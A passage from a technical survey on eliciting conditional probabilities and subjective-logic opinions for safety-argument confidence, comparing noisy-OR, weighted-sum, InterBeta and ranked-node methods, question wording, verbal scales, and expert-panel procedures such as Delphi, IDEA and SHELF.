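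Das asks only about combinations that the expert finds natural. For each state of each parent, the expert names the states of the other parents most likely to occur with it. Das calls the result a compatible configuration. The expert then gives the child's probabilities for each of these configurations, plus a weight for each parent, with the weights adding up to 1. The formula fills every other row with a weighted sum:

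P(C | y₁, …, yₙ) = w₁ × P(C | the configuration compatible with y₁) + … + wₙ × P(C | the configuration compatible with yₙ).

For the strange company, suppose that morale has a weight of 0.5 and the other two have 0.25 each. The formula gives a 40% chance of very low efficiency, a 40% chance of very high efficiency and only a 3% chance of average efficiency. Das thinks the two peaks fairly represent a confusing situation. Ranked nodes with the same weights would put μ at 0.5 and make average efficiency the most likely outcome. Neither answer is obviously right, but the difference matters to someone who needs to know the chance of a very bad outcome, which is high under the formula and low under ranked nodes.

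Das rejects noisy-OR because it assumes that parents don't interact, but his formula allows for interaction only inside the compatible configurations. Everywhere else, a change in one parent shifts the probability by a fixed amount, whatever states the others are in. Suppose the expert on the fit-for-use claim thinks conclusive tests normally go with a completed verification, and inconclusive tests with a missing one. The expert then gives probabilities for those two rows, 0.98 and 0.30. With equal weights, both mixed rows come to 0.64, below the 0.85 and 0.80 the expert would have given. Changing the weights can't fix this, because the formula always makes the two mixed rows add up to 1.28, and the expert's add up to 1.65.

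### Interpolating between anchor rows

In other methods, the expert fills in a few complete rows, called anchors, and the method interpolates the remaining rows. The usual anchors are the best case, where every premise is favourable, and the worst case, where every premise is unfavourable.

*Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input* (Barons, Mascaro and Hanea, 2021) describes several of these methods. In Cain's calculator, experts give the best row, the worst row, and one more row for each step by which a single parent can get worse. Linear interpolation fills in the rest. For three true-or-false premises, the experts answer five of the eight rows. The EBBN method, from *Relieving the Elicitation Burden of Bayesian Belief Networks* (Wisse and colleagues, 2008), needs as many rows as the child has states, plus a weight for each parent, so a true-or-false claim takes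 two rows and the weights. It fills in the rest by piecewise linear interpolation. EBBN requires that each parent's states can be ordered by their influence on the child, so it can't handle a premise that helps in some circumstances and harms in others.

Barons and colleagues test a third method, InterBeta, whose questions are close to ordinary language. The expert first says how likely each outcome is when all the factors are at their best, then when they are all at their worst. Next, the expert names the most important factor and says how important each of the others is by comparison, such as "80% as important".

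The software fits a Beta curve to each anchor and gives every row a weight W between 0 (the worst row) and 1 (the best). It then mixes the parameters of the two curves:

α = W × α(best) + (1 − W) × α(worst), and likewise for β.

Cutting the new curve into equal intervals gives the probabilities for the row. In an example about household food security, the best case has α = 0.6 and β = 1.2, and the worst has α = 1.6 and β = 0.9. A row with a weight of 0.85 gets α = 0.75 and β = 1.155, a curve slightly flatter than the best case. The row weight, W, is normally an average over the parents. If physical access to food is poor (0), availability is good (1), income is moderate (0.5) and the parents are weighted equally, W is 0.5.

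With parent weights alone, each factor has a separate effect, so InterBeta, much like a weighted sum, misses interactions between factors. An expert can express interactions by giving a weight for every row, but must then answer as many questions as there are rows. The ordinary average can be replaced with a geometric one, but Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025) point out in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* that a geometric average is zero whenever any parent is in its worst state. For true-or-false premises, this would make every row with a false premise equal to the worst row.

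InterBeta has a further difficulty with safety claims because they have only two states. Each anchor gives a single probability, which can't determine the two parameters of a Beta curve, so the result depends on which curve the software's random search finds. Barons and colleagues' data on honey bees suggest that this matters. One expert's anchors were 0.80 and 0.07, and InterBeta gave 0.43 to the rows with two of the three factors favourable. Another expert's anchors were similar, at 0.70 and 0.02, but InterBeta gave the same rows only 0.17. Straight-line interpolation would have given 0.56 and 0.47.

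### One table, filled three ways

The honey bee study makes a good test case because ten specialists answered every row of a small yes-or-no table. They judged how likely bees are to be abundant given control of a parasitic mite (A), the weather (B) and the environment (C). The "Experts" column below gives the average of their answers. The other columns show what three methods would have produced if the specialists had answered only the rows in bold.

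| Favourable factors | Experts | Noisy-AND | Noisy-OR | Equal-weight interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.77 | **0.77** | 0.45 | **0.77** |
| A and B | 0.27 | **0.27** | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| A and C | 0.52 | **0.52** | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| B and C | 0.38 | **0.38** | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| A only | 0.24 | 0.18 | **0.24** | 0.33 |
| B only | 0.14 | 0.13 | **0.14** | 0.33 |
| C only | 0.33 | 0.26 | **0.33** | 0.33 |
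| None | 0.11 | 0.09 | **0.11** | 0.11 (**asked**) |

The noisy-AND comes within 0.07 of the specialists in every row it computes. They evidently think that bees need all three conditions, so a single failure causes most of the harm. The noisy-OR uses the same number of answers and is close to the specialists' figures when two factors are favourable, but it is off by 0.32 in the best case. Each factor alone helps the bees little, and the formula can't account for how much all three help together.

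Interpolation between the best and worst rows is too high by 0.13 on average, and by 0.28 when only A and B are favourable. Das's weighted sum would give the same figures if the expert paired favourable states with favourable ones. Changing the weights would shift the error between rows without reducing the average, because the values in the six computed rows always add up to the same total. In a safety argument, errors like these give too much confidence to a case with something missing.

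One extra question can show that a formula is a bad choice. If the analyst using noisy-OR had also asked about the best case, the expert's answer of 0.77 would have ruled out the formula, which gives 0.45. The most useful row to check is one far from the rows the expert has already answered.

### What the comparisons found

Fenton and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave better results when they supplied noisy-OR parameters than when they filled in complete tables. But the relationship they had to describe did follow the noisy-OR pattern, so the experiment shows that the parameters are easier to estimate well than a full table when the formula is right. People also appeared to be more accurate when the question about a link's strength left out the leak.

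Whether the formula is right depends on the subject. Blomaard and colleagues report a study of noisy-MAX, a version of noisy-OR for variables with several states. It was a good fit for up to half the tables in two of the three existing networks studied. They also describe a network for detecting swine fever in which noisy-OR cut the number of parameters from 470 to 348. The researchers cautiously concluded that it could be used for diagnosis.

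Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang (2016), in *Methods for building Conditional Probability Tables of Bayesian Belief Networks*, evaluated five methods for human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to make errors at work. The methods were ranked nodes, EBBN, Cain's calculator, a method by Røed and colleagues, and functional interpolation. In functional interpolation, experts fill in the rows where every parent is in its best or worst state. According to Blomaard and colleagues, it coped best with strong influences and with uncertainty but demanded the most from the experts, while EBBN, Cain's calculator and Røed's method had trouble representing the joint influence of several factors. In most safety arguments, every premise is either true or false, so experts using functional interpolation would have to fill in the whole table and the method would save them no work.

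**Food security and bees.** Barons and colleagues compared InterBeta with two sets of complete tables, the bee table and a table on food security from five experts. Each took about two days to elicit. For food security, which has four possible outcomes, they measured the share of probability that InterBeta put in the wrong category. When InterBeta used only the best and worst rows, this share was 23% to 27%, depending on the expert. Adding weights for the parents reduced it to between 11% and 19%, and using separate weights for each parent's states reduced it only slightly further. For the bee table, Cain's calculator was very accurate, but the experts had to supply almost two thirds of the values.

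The InterBeta results with weights are a best case, because Barons and colleagues had a program search for the weights that best reproduced the experts' own tables instead of asking the experts for weights. This in effect assumes that people can state their weights perfectly. The gain from asking experts for weights is unknown without a trial in which they answer the weight questions.

Blomaard and colleagues applied the same approach on a larger scale, to 34 tables about bees, food security and polar bears, and to simulated tables. The next table gives their results for the largest, which concerns sea ice and has 288 entries. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. Agreement is the share of rows in which the computed table and the experts' table have the same most likely outcome.

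| Method | Numbers asked for | Error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, best and worst rows | 8 | 0.23 | 71% |
| InterBeta with parent weights | 11 | 0.13 | 76% |
| Ranked nodes | 16 | 0.35 | 57% |
| Functional interpolation (best version) | 32 | 0.25 | 63% |
| InterBeta with a weight for every row | 78 | 0.03 | 82% |

Blomaard and colleagues conclude that InterBeta with parent weights offers the best balance, but in their full results ranked nodes had the smaller error in nine of the 16 polar bear tables. Both methods averaged an error of 0.013 for the ten individual bee experts, whose tables most resemble those in a safety argument. InterBeta's clear advantage was in the food security tables, where income matters far more than the other factors.

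They also found that experts may not need to judge the extreme cases. In a variant called ExtraBeta, the expert judges one fairly good and one fairly bad row, both familiar, and the software extrapolates to better and worse rows. Many pairs of rows worked as well as the best and worst cases, provided the two were far enough apart. This could suit safety work, where nobody may have seen a system with every premise false. More answers don't always help, though. Adding an anchor in the middle of the sea ice table raised its error from 0.13 to 0.65 when parent weights were used.

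**A software laboratory.** In *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support*, Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues (2026) built two networks at a research laboratory in Brazil, one for choosing software features and the other for choosing screen designs. Two expert practitioners on each project answered the questions for Das's weighted sum and for ranked nodes. A specialist chose the ranked-node rule, and a program searched for weights and a variance to match the probabilities the experts had given for extreme cases. Collecting the weighted-sum answers took 93 minutes for six tables and 41 minutes for four.

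The researchers then ran 15 invented scenarios through the networks and compared the most likely result (low, medium or high value) with what the experts expected. The weighted sum method matched the experts in 13 scenarios, and the ranked nodes method matched them in eight. In every mismatch, under both methods, the experts expected low value and the network gave a higher one, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety argument. The choice of rule may be partly responsible, since the specialist filled all six tables in the first network using a weighted maximum, which lets one good factor hide a bad one.

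Both methods ranked the options the laboratory had chosen near the top, but they often gave very different probabilities. For one screen design, the weighted sum gave a 77% chance of low value, while ranked nodes gave an 89% chance of high value. Agreement on a ranking is therefore weak support for the probabilities, which a safety case usually depends on. The study covered only four experts and one organisation, too few to show which method is better in general. The scenarios also tested whether the results matched the experts' expectations, not what later happened.

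### From probabilities to opinions

As published, these methods fill tables with single probabilities, not opinions. This is true even of InterBeta, which uses Beta curves. Opinions also correspond to Beta curves, but InterBeta's curves describe how the outcome varies and don't record how much evidence lies behind the expert's answer. Barons and colleagues mention that a later version might express the expert's confidence as an equivalent number of observations, which is essentially what the counts r and s do in an opinion.

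Noisy-OR is the easiest to extend. Yuan and colleagues' disjunctive template is in effect already an extension, because its expected probabilities follow the noisy-OR formula with no leak if every negative conditional is full disbelief. Hobbs and colleagues say their technique would work equally well with Dempster–Shafer annotations. *Simplifying Probability Elicitation and Uncertainty Modeling in Bayesian Networks* (Paulson, Carroll and colleagues, 2011) uses Dempster–Shafer theory to let experts state how ignorant they feel about their own estimates.

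The extension would separate disbelief from uncertainty, as the test-and-proof example shows. Idmessaoud and colleagues' rules for a disjunctive step, with weights of 0.17 and 1.0, again give a belief of 0.58 that the algorithm is correct. If the doubts about the tests and the proof come only from a lack of checking, the other 0.42 is all uncertainty, and a review of the proof could shift it towards belief or disbelief. If a reviewer has already found a suspicious step in the proof, some of the 0.42 should be disbelief, although noisy-OR gives 0.58 in both cases.

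A weighted sum of opinions is also possible, because averaging belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately still gives three numbers that add up to 1. The result from a ranked node can't be turned directly into an opinion, because its variance mixes real variation in the outcome with the expert's lack of knowledge, and someone would have to separate the two first.

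## Wording the questions and recording the answers

Most experts find it hard to judge a conditional probability written as a formula. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 1999) describes asking two cancer specialists for the probabilities in a Bayesian network about oesophageal cancer. The specialists had trouble with the mathematical notation, so the team replaced each formula with a sentence or two describing a patient and a question about how likely a particular finding was. The specialists understood these descriptions easily and often thought of actual patients while reading them.

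### Both questions for one link

The same approach works for a safety argument. Take the earlier claim that a component implements its requirement, with the premise that the version about to ship passed the full test suite. The two questions could read:

> Suppose that the version about to ship passed the full test suite. Treat this as settled, whatever you think of the records. How likely is it that the component implements its requirement?

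> Now suppose the version about to ship did not pass the full test suite, either because it failed a test or because nobody ran the suite on this version. How likely is it that the component implements its requirement?

Pope and Jøsang (2005), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, give a similar pair of templates to intelligence analysts, who weigh evidence for rival explanations. They also tell analysts to answer as though they knew nothing about any other item of evidence, because people can't weigh more than about four factors at once, even when they believe they are weighing dozens. An answer influenced by the rest of the evidence also biases the result and is hard for others to follow.

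This instruction suits methods in which the expert judges each premise by itself. For a full table or a noisy-OR, the question has to state whether each of the other premises is true or false.

If an expert considers each premise in isolation, the analyst can check the answers for consistency. The probability of a claim must lie between its probability if a premise is true and its probability if that premise is false, so the ranges for different premises of the same claim have to overlap. Suppose an expert gives 0.75 and 0.25 for the premise about tests, and 0.95 and 0.80 for the premise about a design review. The first pair puts the claim's probability at 0.75 or less, and the second puts it at 0.80 or more. At least one of the four numbers must be wrong, and the analyst can ask the expert to revisit them before calculating anything.

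### Doubt about the premise

An expert who distrusts the test records may give a lower answer to the first question without noticing. The calculation then counts the same doubt twice. In the original example, confidence in the premise was 0.9 and the conditionals were 0.75 and 0.25, which gave the claim 0.70. If the expert reduces the 0.75 by a tenth to allow for the records, the result drops to

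0.9 × 0.675 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.63.

The error also persists after the team resolves the doubt about the records, when confidence in the claim should rise to 0.75 but rises only to 0.675. A follow-up question can reveal the error: "Would your answer change if someone proved that the records are right?" If the expert says yes, the original answer included doubt about the premise.

A safety team could also get better answers by asking for both conditionals before the test results arrive, when a failure is still a real possibility. Pope and Jøsang point out that analysts who already know the evidence is true tend to see no point in considering what would follow if it were false. They call this a mistake, because the model becomes useless if the evidence later changes or turns out to be uncertain.

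### Questions asked backwards

Published figures often give the reverse of the conditional probability needed. In *Probabilities for a probabilistic network*, van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2002) found statements that, for example, 70% of patients with oesophageal cancer are smokers, but their network needed the probability that a smoker develops the disease. Papers also reported how often a symptom occurs when its cause is present, but not always how often it occurs when the cause is absent.

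Experts make the same substitution in their heads. Pope and Jøsang discuss the example of krypton, a gas that nuclear enrichment gives off. An analyst asked how likely an enrichment programme is if inspectors detect krypton will probably answer "very". But oil companies also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so in an oil-producing country it is much weaker evidence of enrichment. The analyst is more likely to remember the pipelines if asked how likely krypton would be without an enrichment programme.

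They advise asking in the direction of cause and effect. The component's quality affects the test result, so the questions for the link above would become "If the component implements its requirement, how likely is it to pass the full test suite?" and "If it doesn't, how likely is it to pass?" The second question makes the expert think about faults that the tests would miss. With answers of 0.99 and 0.05 and a base rate of 0.5, Bayes' rule gives the 0.95 and 0.01 calculated earlier.

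When the premise is a cause of the conclusion, it is better to ask how likely the conclusion is given the premise than the reverse. In 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against placing strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst who considers how likely such a warning would be if missiles were on their way might treat it as a sign that they were, although Kennedy presumably meant to deter the shipment. Asking how likely a shipment is after a warning helps the analyst remember the deterrent effect. In a safety argument, a guard rail or an independent monitor is a cause of safety, and experts can judge directly how safe the system is with and without it.

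Reversing a conditional probability requires a base rate. For a one-off event, Pope and Jøsang recommend giving every possibility equal weight, which means a base rate of 0.5 for a true-or-false claim. Anyone with a reason to prefer another figure should enter that reason as evidence, because otherwise it may influence both the base rate and the conditionals.

This confusion is hard to avoid, even for people warning others about it. To illustrate deduction, Pope and Jøsang describe an infectious disease that 95% of people catch after contact with a carrier, and add that about 10% of those infected had no such contact. They use this 10% as the chance of infection without contact, and calculate that a patient with a 10% chance of contact has a 19% chance of infection. If the patient is typical of the area, the chance of infection without contact is only about 1%, and the patient's overall chance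 of infection is about 11%. In their next example, they swap the false-positive and false-negative rates of a medical test. This gives someone who tests positive a one in three chance of having the disease, but the rates they describe in words imply one in two.

### What "false" covers

The false-premise question is difficult partly because a premise can be false in several ways. If the version about to ship failed a test, it is almost certainly faulty. If the record simply belongs to an older version, the component may well be fine. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the expert puts the claim at 0.05 in the first situation and 0.55 in the second, and thinks that a false premise would be due to a failed test 60% of the time. The negative conditional is then

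0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.25.

Two concrete situations are easier to imagine than "the premise is false", and the expert's reasoning is now written down. The split also shows that the 0.25 can go out of date. If the team confirms that the record belongs to the right version but still isn't sure that every test passed, the premise can only be false because a test failed, and the negative conditional drops to 0.05. A premise like this would be better split into two, one about the record and one about the result.

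### Numbers and ranges

The most direct way to record an answer is a mark on a line from 0 to 100. Van der Gaag and colleagues tried this first, with a third anchor at 50. The specialists disliked the line because it gave them so little guidance. They also had to mark several answers on the same line, and tended to space the marks to look neat.

Two standard alternatives worked no better. In the first, the specialists had to imagine a hundred patients with the same characteristics and say how many would show a particular finding. They found this close to impossible because the disease is uncommon in the Netherlands and some combinations of characteristics are very rare. Safety engineers would have the same trouble imagining a hundred copies of a one-off system. The second was a lottery, in which the expert chooses between a bet on the event and a bet with known odds, with the odds adjusted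 until the two seem equally attractive. The specialists found many of these bets hard to imagine because the situations were rare or unethical, and each bet took too long for a network that needed thousands of probabilities.

An expert who doesn't want to commit to a single number can give a range, such as 0.6 to 0.9. There are at least two ways to turn this into an opinion. In Dempster–Shafer theory, the lower end is the belief that the evidence already supports, and the upper end is the most that further evidence could justify. The range then becomes an opinion with belief 0.6, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.3. But the expert may have meant "I'm 90% sure the true probability is in this range". The Beta distribution that fits this description corresponds to an opinion with belief of about 0.72, disbelief 0.18 and uncertainty 0.10.

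The two opinions have nearly the same expected probability, 0.75 and 0.77 at a base rate of 0.5, but the first is equivalent to evidence from about five past cases and the second to evidence from about eighteen. The second therefore has far more influence when an analyst fuses it with another source, so the form should state what the ends of the range mean.

### Past cases

If there are records of past cases, the analyst can sort them by whether the premise was true and count how often the claim was true in each group. In the earlier example, the positive conditional came from the ten components that passed the suite. If two more components had shipped without passing and both were faulty, the negative conditional would be (0, 0.50, 0.50), with an expected probability of 0.25.

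The negative conditional is based on only two components, and its uncertainty of 0.50 correctly reflects that. The formula can't show whether those two were typical of components that never passed. A company usually has some special reason for shipping a component without a pass, so the shipped ones may be better or worse than the rest.

An analyst can run the same formula in reverse to check opinions that experts give without data. An opinion with belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u is equivalent to seeing 2b/u favourable cases and 2d/u unfavourable ones. For example, (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) is equivalent to seven successes and one failure. The positive conditional in Herd and colleagues' worked argument, (0.95, 0, 0.05), is equivalent to 38 successes and no failures. The analyst can read these counts back to the expert and ask whether they seem reasonable. An opinion with no uncertainty, such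 as the full disbelief that Herd and colleagues use for their negative conditionals, is equivalent to an infinite number of cases, so it can't be a summary of experience.

### Likelihood in words

Pope and Jøsang let the analyst choose one of nine levels of likelihood and one of five levels of certainty, for example "unlikely and very uncertain". Each combination corresponds to a cell in a grid, with expected probability along one side and uncertainty along the other. The software takes the centre of the cell and works out the opinion:

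b = E − a·u, d = 1 − b − u,

where E is the expected probability, u is the uncertainty and a is the base rate.

Some combinations of likelihood and certainty are impossible. If the base rate is two thirds, a claim about which almost nothing is known has an expected probability near two thirds, so it can't be "unlikely and very uncertain", though it could be if the base rate were one third. Pope and Jøsang would remove impossible combinations from the form.

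Under this method, each project decides how many levels to use and where one ends and the next begins. Herd and colleagues refer to the method for cases without data, so a team that follows their advice still has to set these boundaries itself.

### Decision and confidence

In *Support for argument structures review and assessment* (Cyra and Górski, 2011), the assessor first decides whether a statement is "acceptable", "tolerable", "opposable" or "rejectable", based on the balance of evidence for and against it. The assessor then picks one of six levels of confidence, from "lack of confidence" to "for sure", based on how much more evidence it would take to be sure of this decision. If there is no evidence, the answer is "lack of confidence" and the decision doesn't matter.

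With evenly spaced levels, the four decisions are worth 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the confidence levels are worth 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The conversion is simple:

b = confidence × decision, d = confidence × (1 − decision), u = 1 − confidence.

*Eliciting conditional probabilities and opinions for confidence in safety arguments* gives the example of a claim that some medical devices conform to a European directive. If the evidence is good but the devices have not yet been formally certified, the assessor answers "with very high confidence acceptable", which gives (0.8, 0, 0.2).

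In another version of the example, the devices meet most of the directive's requirements but miss an important one, and some evidence is still outstanding. The answer is "with high confidence opposable", or (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). This is odd as a degree of belief, because a device that misses an important requirement doesn't conform, so disbelief should be close to 1. The calculation requires a judgment of how likely the devices are to conform, but the assessor seems to have judged how nearly they conform. Words such as "tolerable" and "opposable" encourage this kind of answer because people normally use them to rate quality.

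The same scale covers warrants. The assessor gives one answer per warrant, and the type of step determines what happens when a premise fails. The assessor therefore does not have to say what follows if a premise is false, but whoever chooses the type of step in effect answers that question.

### One answer, two conversions

Suppose an expert answers the first question about the component with "It's likely, and I'm only slightly uncertain." To convert this with Pope and Jøsang's method, a team has to choose the boundaries of each level. The table below uses very narrow levels at either end and divides the rest of the scale equally, so "likely" runs from 0.71 to 0.86 and "slightly uncertain" from 0 to 0.33. On Cyra and Górski's scale, the closest level of confidence is "very high", but "likely" falls between "tolerable" and "acceptable". The base rate is 0.5 throughout.

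| Conversion | Category | Opinion (b, d, u) | Expected probability | After three such steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope and Jøsang | Likely, slightly uncertain | (0.70, 0.13, 0.17) | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Cyra and Górski | With very high confidence tolerable | (0.53, 0.27, 0.20) | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Cyra and Górski | With very high confidence acceptable | (0.80, 0.00, 0.20) | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The last column assumes that the evidence is certain, that the expert gives the same answer at three steps in a row, and that each claim is false if its premise is false. The same words then give the top claim a probability anywhere from 0.25 to 0.73, depending only on the choice of scale and, within Cyra and Górski's scale, on whether "likely" is rounded up or down.

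The two methods also treat the base rate differently. In Pope and Jøsang's method, the word "likely" fixes the expected probability, and the opinion depends on the base rate. Cyra and Górski's words fix the opinion instead, so the expected probability depends on the base rate. For example, "with low confidence acceptable" is always the opinion (0.4, 0, 0.6), which gives an expected probability of 0.70 at a base rate of 0.5 but 0.46 at 0.1. A team should tell its experts whether they are judging the overall likelihood or just the balance of the evidence.

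### Where the words sit on the scale

Cyra and Górski had no evidence that even spacing was right, so they ran an experiment to find better spacing. They recruited 31 final-year master's students in information technology and gave them a two-hour lecture on this type of argument. Each student assessed the conclusions of five short arguments, using ten different sets of ratings for each argument's parts, and later repeated ten of the 50 assessments. Cyra and Górski then adjusted the spacing to bring the calculated results as close as possible to the students' answers. They did this separately for each type of step, so the same word can stand for different numbers in different parts of an argument.

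When students repeated an assessment, their answers typically differed by about one level of confidence (0.84 to 1.03, depending on the type of step) and by 0.62 to 0.87 of a level on the decision scale. If the levels are evenly spaced, one level of confidence equals 0.2 of uncertainty. An analyst therefore shouldn't read much into the difference between "high" and "very high" confidence, and a scale with more levels would probably add little information. The true differences may be larger, because Cyra and Górski excluded students whose answers seemed unreasonable. Experienced assessors might be more consistent.

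The calculated results were about as close to the students' answers as the students' repeated answers were to each other. But Cyra and Górski had fitted the scale's spacing to those same answers, so this agreement doesn't show how well the scale would predict other people's answers.

Van der Gaag and colleagues took more care over the words themselves. They first asked people which expressions of probability they commonly used, and kept the seven most frequent. Other participants ranked these expressions, and a further study measured how far apart they were. The English translations and approximate values are:

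| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Certain | 100% |
| Probable | 85% |
| Expected | 75% |
| Fifty-fifty | 50% |
| Uncertain | 25% |
| Improbable | 15% |
| Impossible | 0% |

The finished scale was a vertical line with numbers and words. The words were near the numbers instead of directly beside them, to show that they were separate reference points and not translations of the numbers. The cancer specialists found the combination helpful. They thought in numbers when a description was familiar and in words when they were less sure.

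The two specialists took "improbable" to mean 5% or less, when the studies had put it at about 15%, because oncologists hardly ever say "impossible", especially to patients, and use "improbable" for things that almost never happen. Safety engineers have similar habits, since some standards give words such as "remote" a fixed numerical meaning. A short trial with the actual experts would show whether they read the words as intended.

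### Asking safety experts

Wang, Guiochet and Motet (2017), in *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments*, also ask experts for a decision and their confidence in it, but only for the lowest-level claims. They convert the answers into Dempster–Shafer belief values and calculate the values for the other claims with a formula for each type of step in the argument. A survey of safety experts provided a first check of the method.

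A later paper, *Modelling Confidence in Railway Safety Case* (2018), surveys safety experts to obtain the strengths of the steps themselves. European railway standards recommend certain development techniques for each level of safety, without stating how a technique contributes to the safety objectives. The researchers drew this missing argument, used the survey to estimate how much confidence each part deserves, and applied the results to a system that stops train wheels from sliding. Because many projects follow the same standards, a team could reuse such answers and ask its own experts only about what is unusual in its project. But the reused answers would describe what a technique normally achieves, and a project may have applied it badly.

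Idmessaoud and colleagues obtain the weights for their logical rules from a questionnaire, which they improved over several papers, including *Quantifying confidence of safety cases with belief functions* (2021). With a single premise, the two conditional questions are enough. Belief in the claim if the premise is true gives the weight of the favourable rule, and disbelief in the claim if the premise is false gives the weight of the unfavourable rule.

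This model can't represent an answer that mixes belief and disbelief. On Cyra and Górski's scale, "with very high confidence tolerable" means belief of 0.53 and disbelief of 0.27. The 0.53 can serve as the weight of the favourable rule, but the 0.27 can't be used, because a true premise can't count against the claim in this model. The analyst has to turn the 0.27 into uncertainty or ask the expert to choose again. A questionnaire therefore has to offer only the answers that its model can use.

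In 2022, Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet tried the questionnaire on an argument about a machine-learning version of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Christophe Gabreau, who had co-written a paper on certifying this version, answered the questions. The trial shows that someone who knows a real system well can complete the questionnaire. Because there was only one main respondent, we can't tell whether another expert would give similar answers. Someone who has worked on a system's certification may also judge the system more favourably than an outside assessor would.

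In *Uncertainty in Assurance Case Pattern for Machine Learning*, Idmessaoud, Farges and colleagues (2024) describe an elicitation method that captures qualitative and quantitative uncertainty at the same time. They demonstrate it on an argument about the robustness of machine-learning models and plan to build it into Capella, a systems engineering tool.

### Keeping the answers as ranks

All of these conversions add information the expert never gave. An expert who chooses "high" over "medium" ranks the two levels but doesn't say how far apart they are. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* describes the usual numbers as "often a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs". Idmessaoud and colleagues therefore developed an alternative that keeps the answers as ranks on an ordered scale.

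Ranks can't be added or multiplied, so the qualitative theory uses the larger of two ranks in place of a sum and the smaller in place of a product. If trust in a premise is "high" and trust in the rule is "medium", belief in the claim is "medium". This result doesn't depend on assumptions about how far apart the ranks are, which caused the disagreement between 0.25 and 0.73 in the earlier example.

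The disadvantage is that small doubts no longer accumulate, as in the three-valued method of Hafver and colleagues. A claim that needs ten premises with "high" support has "high" support itself, just as it would with one. Ranks are therefore good for finding the weakest part of an argument, but they can't provide a probability for a project that has to meet a numerical target.

### A thousand answers from two specialists

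The oesophageal cancer network gives some idea of how many conditional judgments experts can provide. Van der Gaag and colleagues concentrated on 40 of its more than 70 variables. These 40 describe the tumour and how far it has spread, and they need about 1,000 probabilities. The largest table that required judgment had 80 entries. Another had 144, but these were all 0 or 1 because the stage of a cancer follows by definition from its depth and spread.

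The specialists gave 150 to 200 answers per hour, or one every 18 to 24 seconds, using the written descriptions and the scale with words and numbers. This is faster than the half minute per decision that Diemert and Weber assumed for safety arguments, which makes their figure more plausible than it first appears. The team printed two or three questions to a sheet and grouped those about the same kind of patient, so that the specialists didn't have to keep imagining a new situation.

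This speed required a lot of preparation. The specialists met the team for two hours every two weeks over about two months, and the team spent about ten hours preparing the text for each meeting. The specialists also knew that rough figures would do, because the team planned to find out which ones affected the results most and refine those later.

To test the network, the team entered the symptoms and test results of 156 real patients. For 85% of them, the stage with the highest probability matched the one in the patient's records. That is encouraging for figures produced so quickly, but the comparison tests only whether the correct stage ranked first out of six. A network that gave the correct stage a 40% chance could pass as easily as one that gave it 95%, and in a safety argument that difference could decide whether a system is approved. The stage in the records is also the treating doctor's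 assessment, which may have been wrong.

Herd and colleagues' method could require 288 conditional opinions for an argument of average published size. If each opinion needs one choice of likelihood and one of certainty, an expert giving 150 answers per hour would need about four hours. Preparing the questions at the same rate as van der Gaag's team would take about 19 more hours. Safety experts would probably answer more slowly than the cancer specialists, who could draw on years of patients with the same disease, because an engineer may be judging a design that nobody has operated before. Herd and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners' main concern about quantitative methods was the extra effort, combined with too little guidance on how to use them. Written questions and a tested scale would provide some of that guidance, but preparing them would add to the effort.

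## Running a panel of experts or language models

A safety argument usually covers more fields than one person knows well, and even a specialist can be far off on a conditional question. Asking several people helps with both problems. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of natural resource management, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) found that pooled judgments almost always did better than individual ones. But people tend to copy one another if they talk too early, and if they never talk, they may be answering different questions without knowing it. Established procedures deal with these two risks in different ways.

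### Four established procedures

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. As *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes it, every expert reads the same briefing and independently gives a probability with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of where the experts agree and disagree, and of the outliers' reasons. The experts revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. The final figure is usually the mean or median of the last round. Anonymity keeps a senior colleague's opinion from carrying extra weight. A three-round study typically takes three to four months. If the panel is estimating dozens of conditional probabilities, the facilitator also has to summarise a separate debate for each one in every round.

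The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a shorter version of Delphi in which the experts talk to each other. They answer alone, discuss their answers as a group, and then answer alone again. An analyst averages the second set of answers. The experts use the discussion to share evidence and settle what the question means, and they don't have to reach a consensus. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the protocol in detail.

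For each quantity, an expert in an IDEA study gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the percentage chance that the range contains the truth. Since experts choose their own percentages, the analyst rescales the ranges before comparing them. Suppose an expert's best guess for a positive conditional is 0.75, and the expert is 70% confident that the true value is between 0.60 and 0.85. To turn this into a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance on each side of the best guess by 90/70, which gives 0.56 to 0.88.

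In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the experts meet with a facilitator, and each privately writes down a plausible range, a median and two quartiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group, who discuss the differences. The group then agrees on a single curve by asking what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. SHELF brings out the reasons behind an answer better than any other procedure here, but it's slow. At 45 minutes each, 40 conditionals would take 30 hours of meetings.

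Roger Cooke's classical model tests the experts. Each of them gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for about ten quantities from their field whose true values the analyst knows, and does the same for the quantities of real interest. If an expert's percentiles are well judged, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest percentile, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the highest. For N test questions, the analyst compares these expected shares p with the observed shares s by calculating

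2N × the sum of sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ) over the four intervals.

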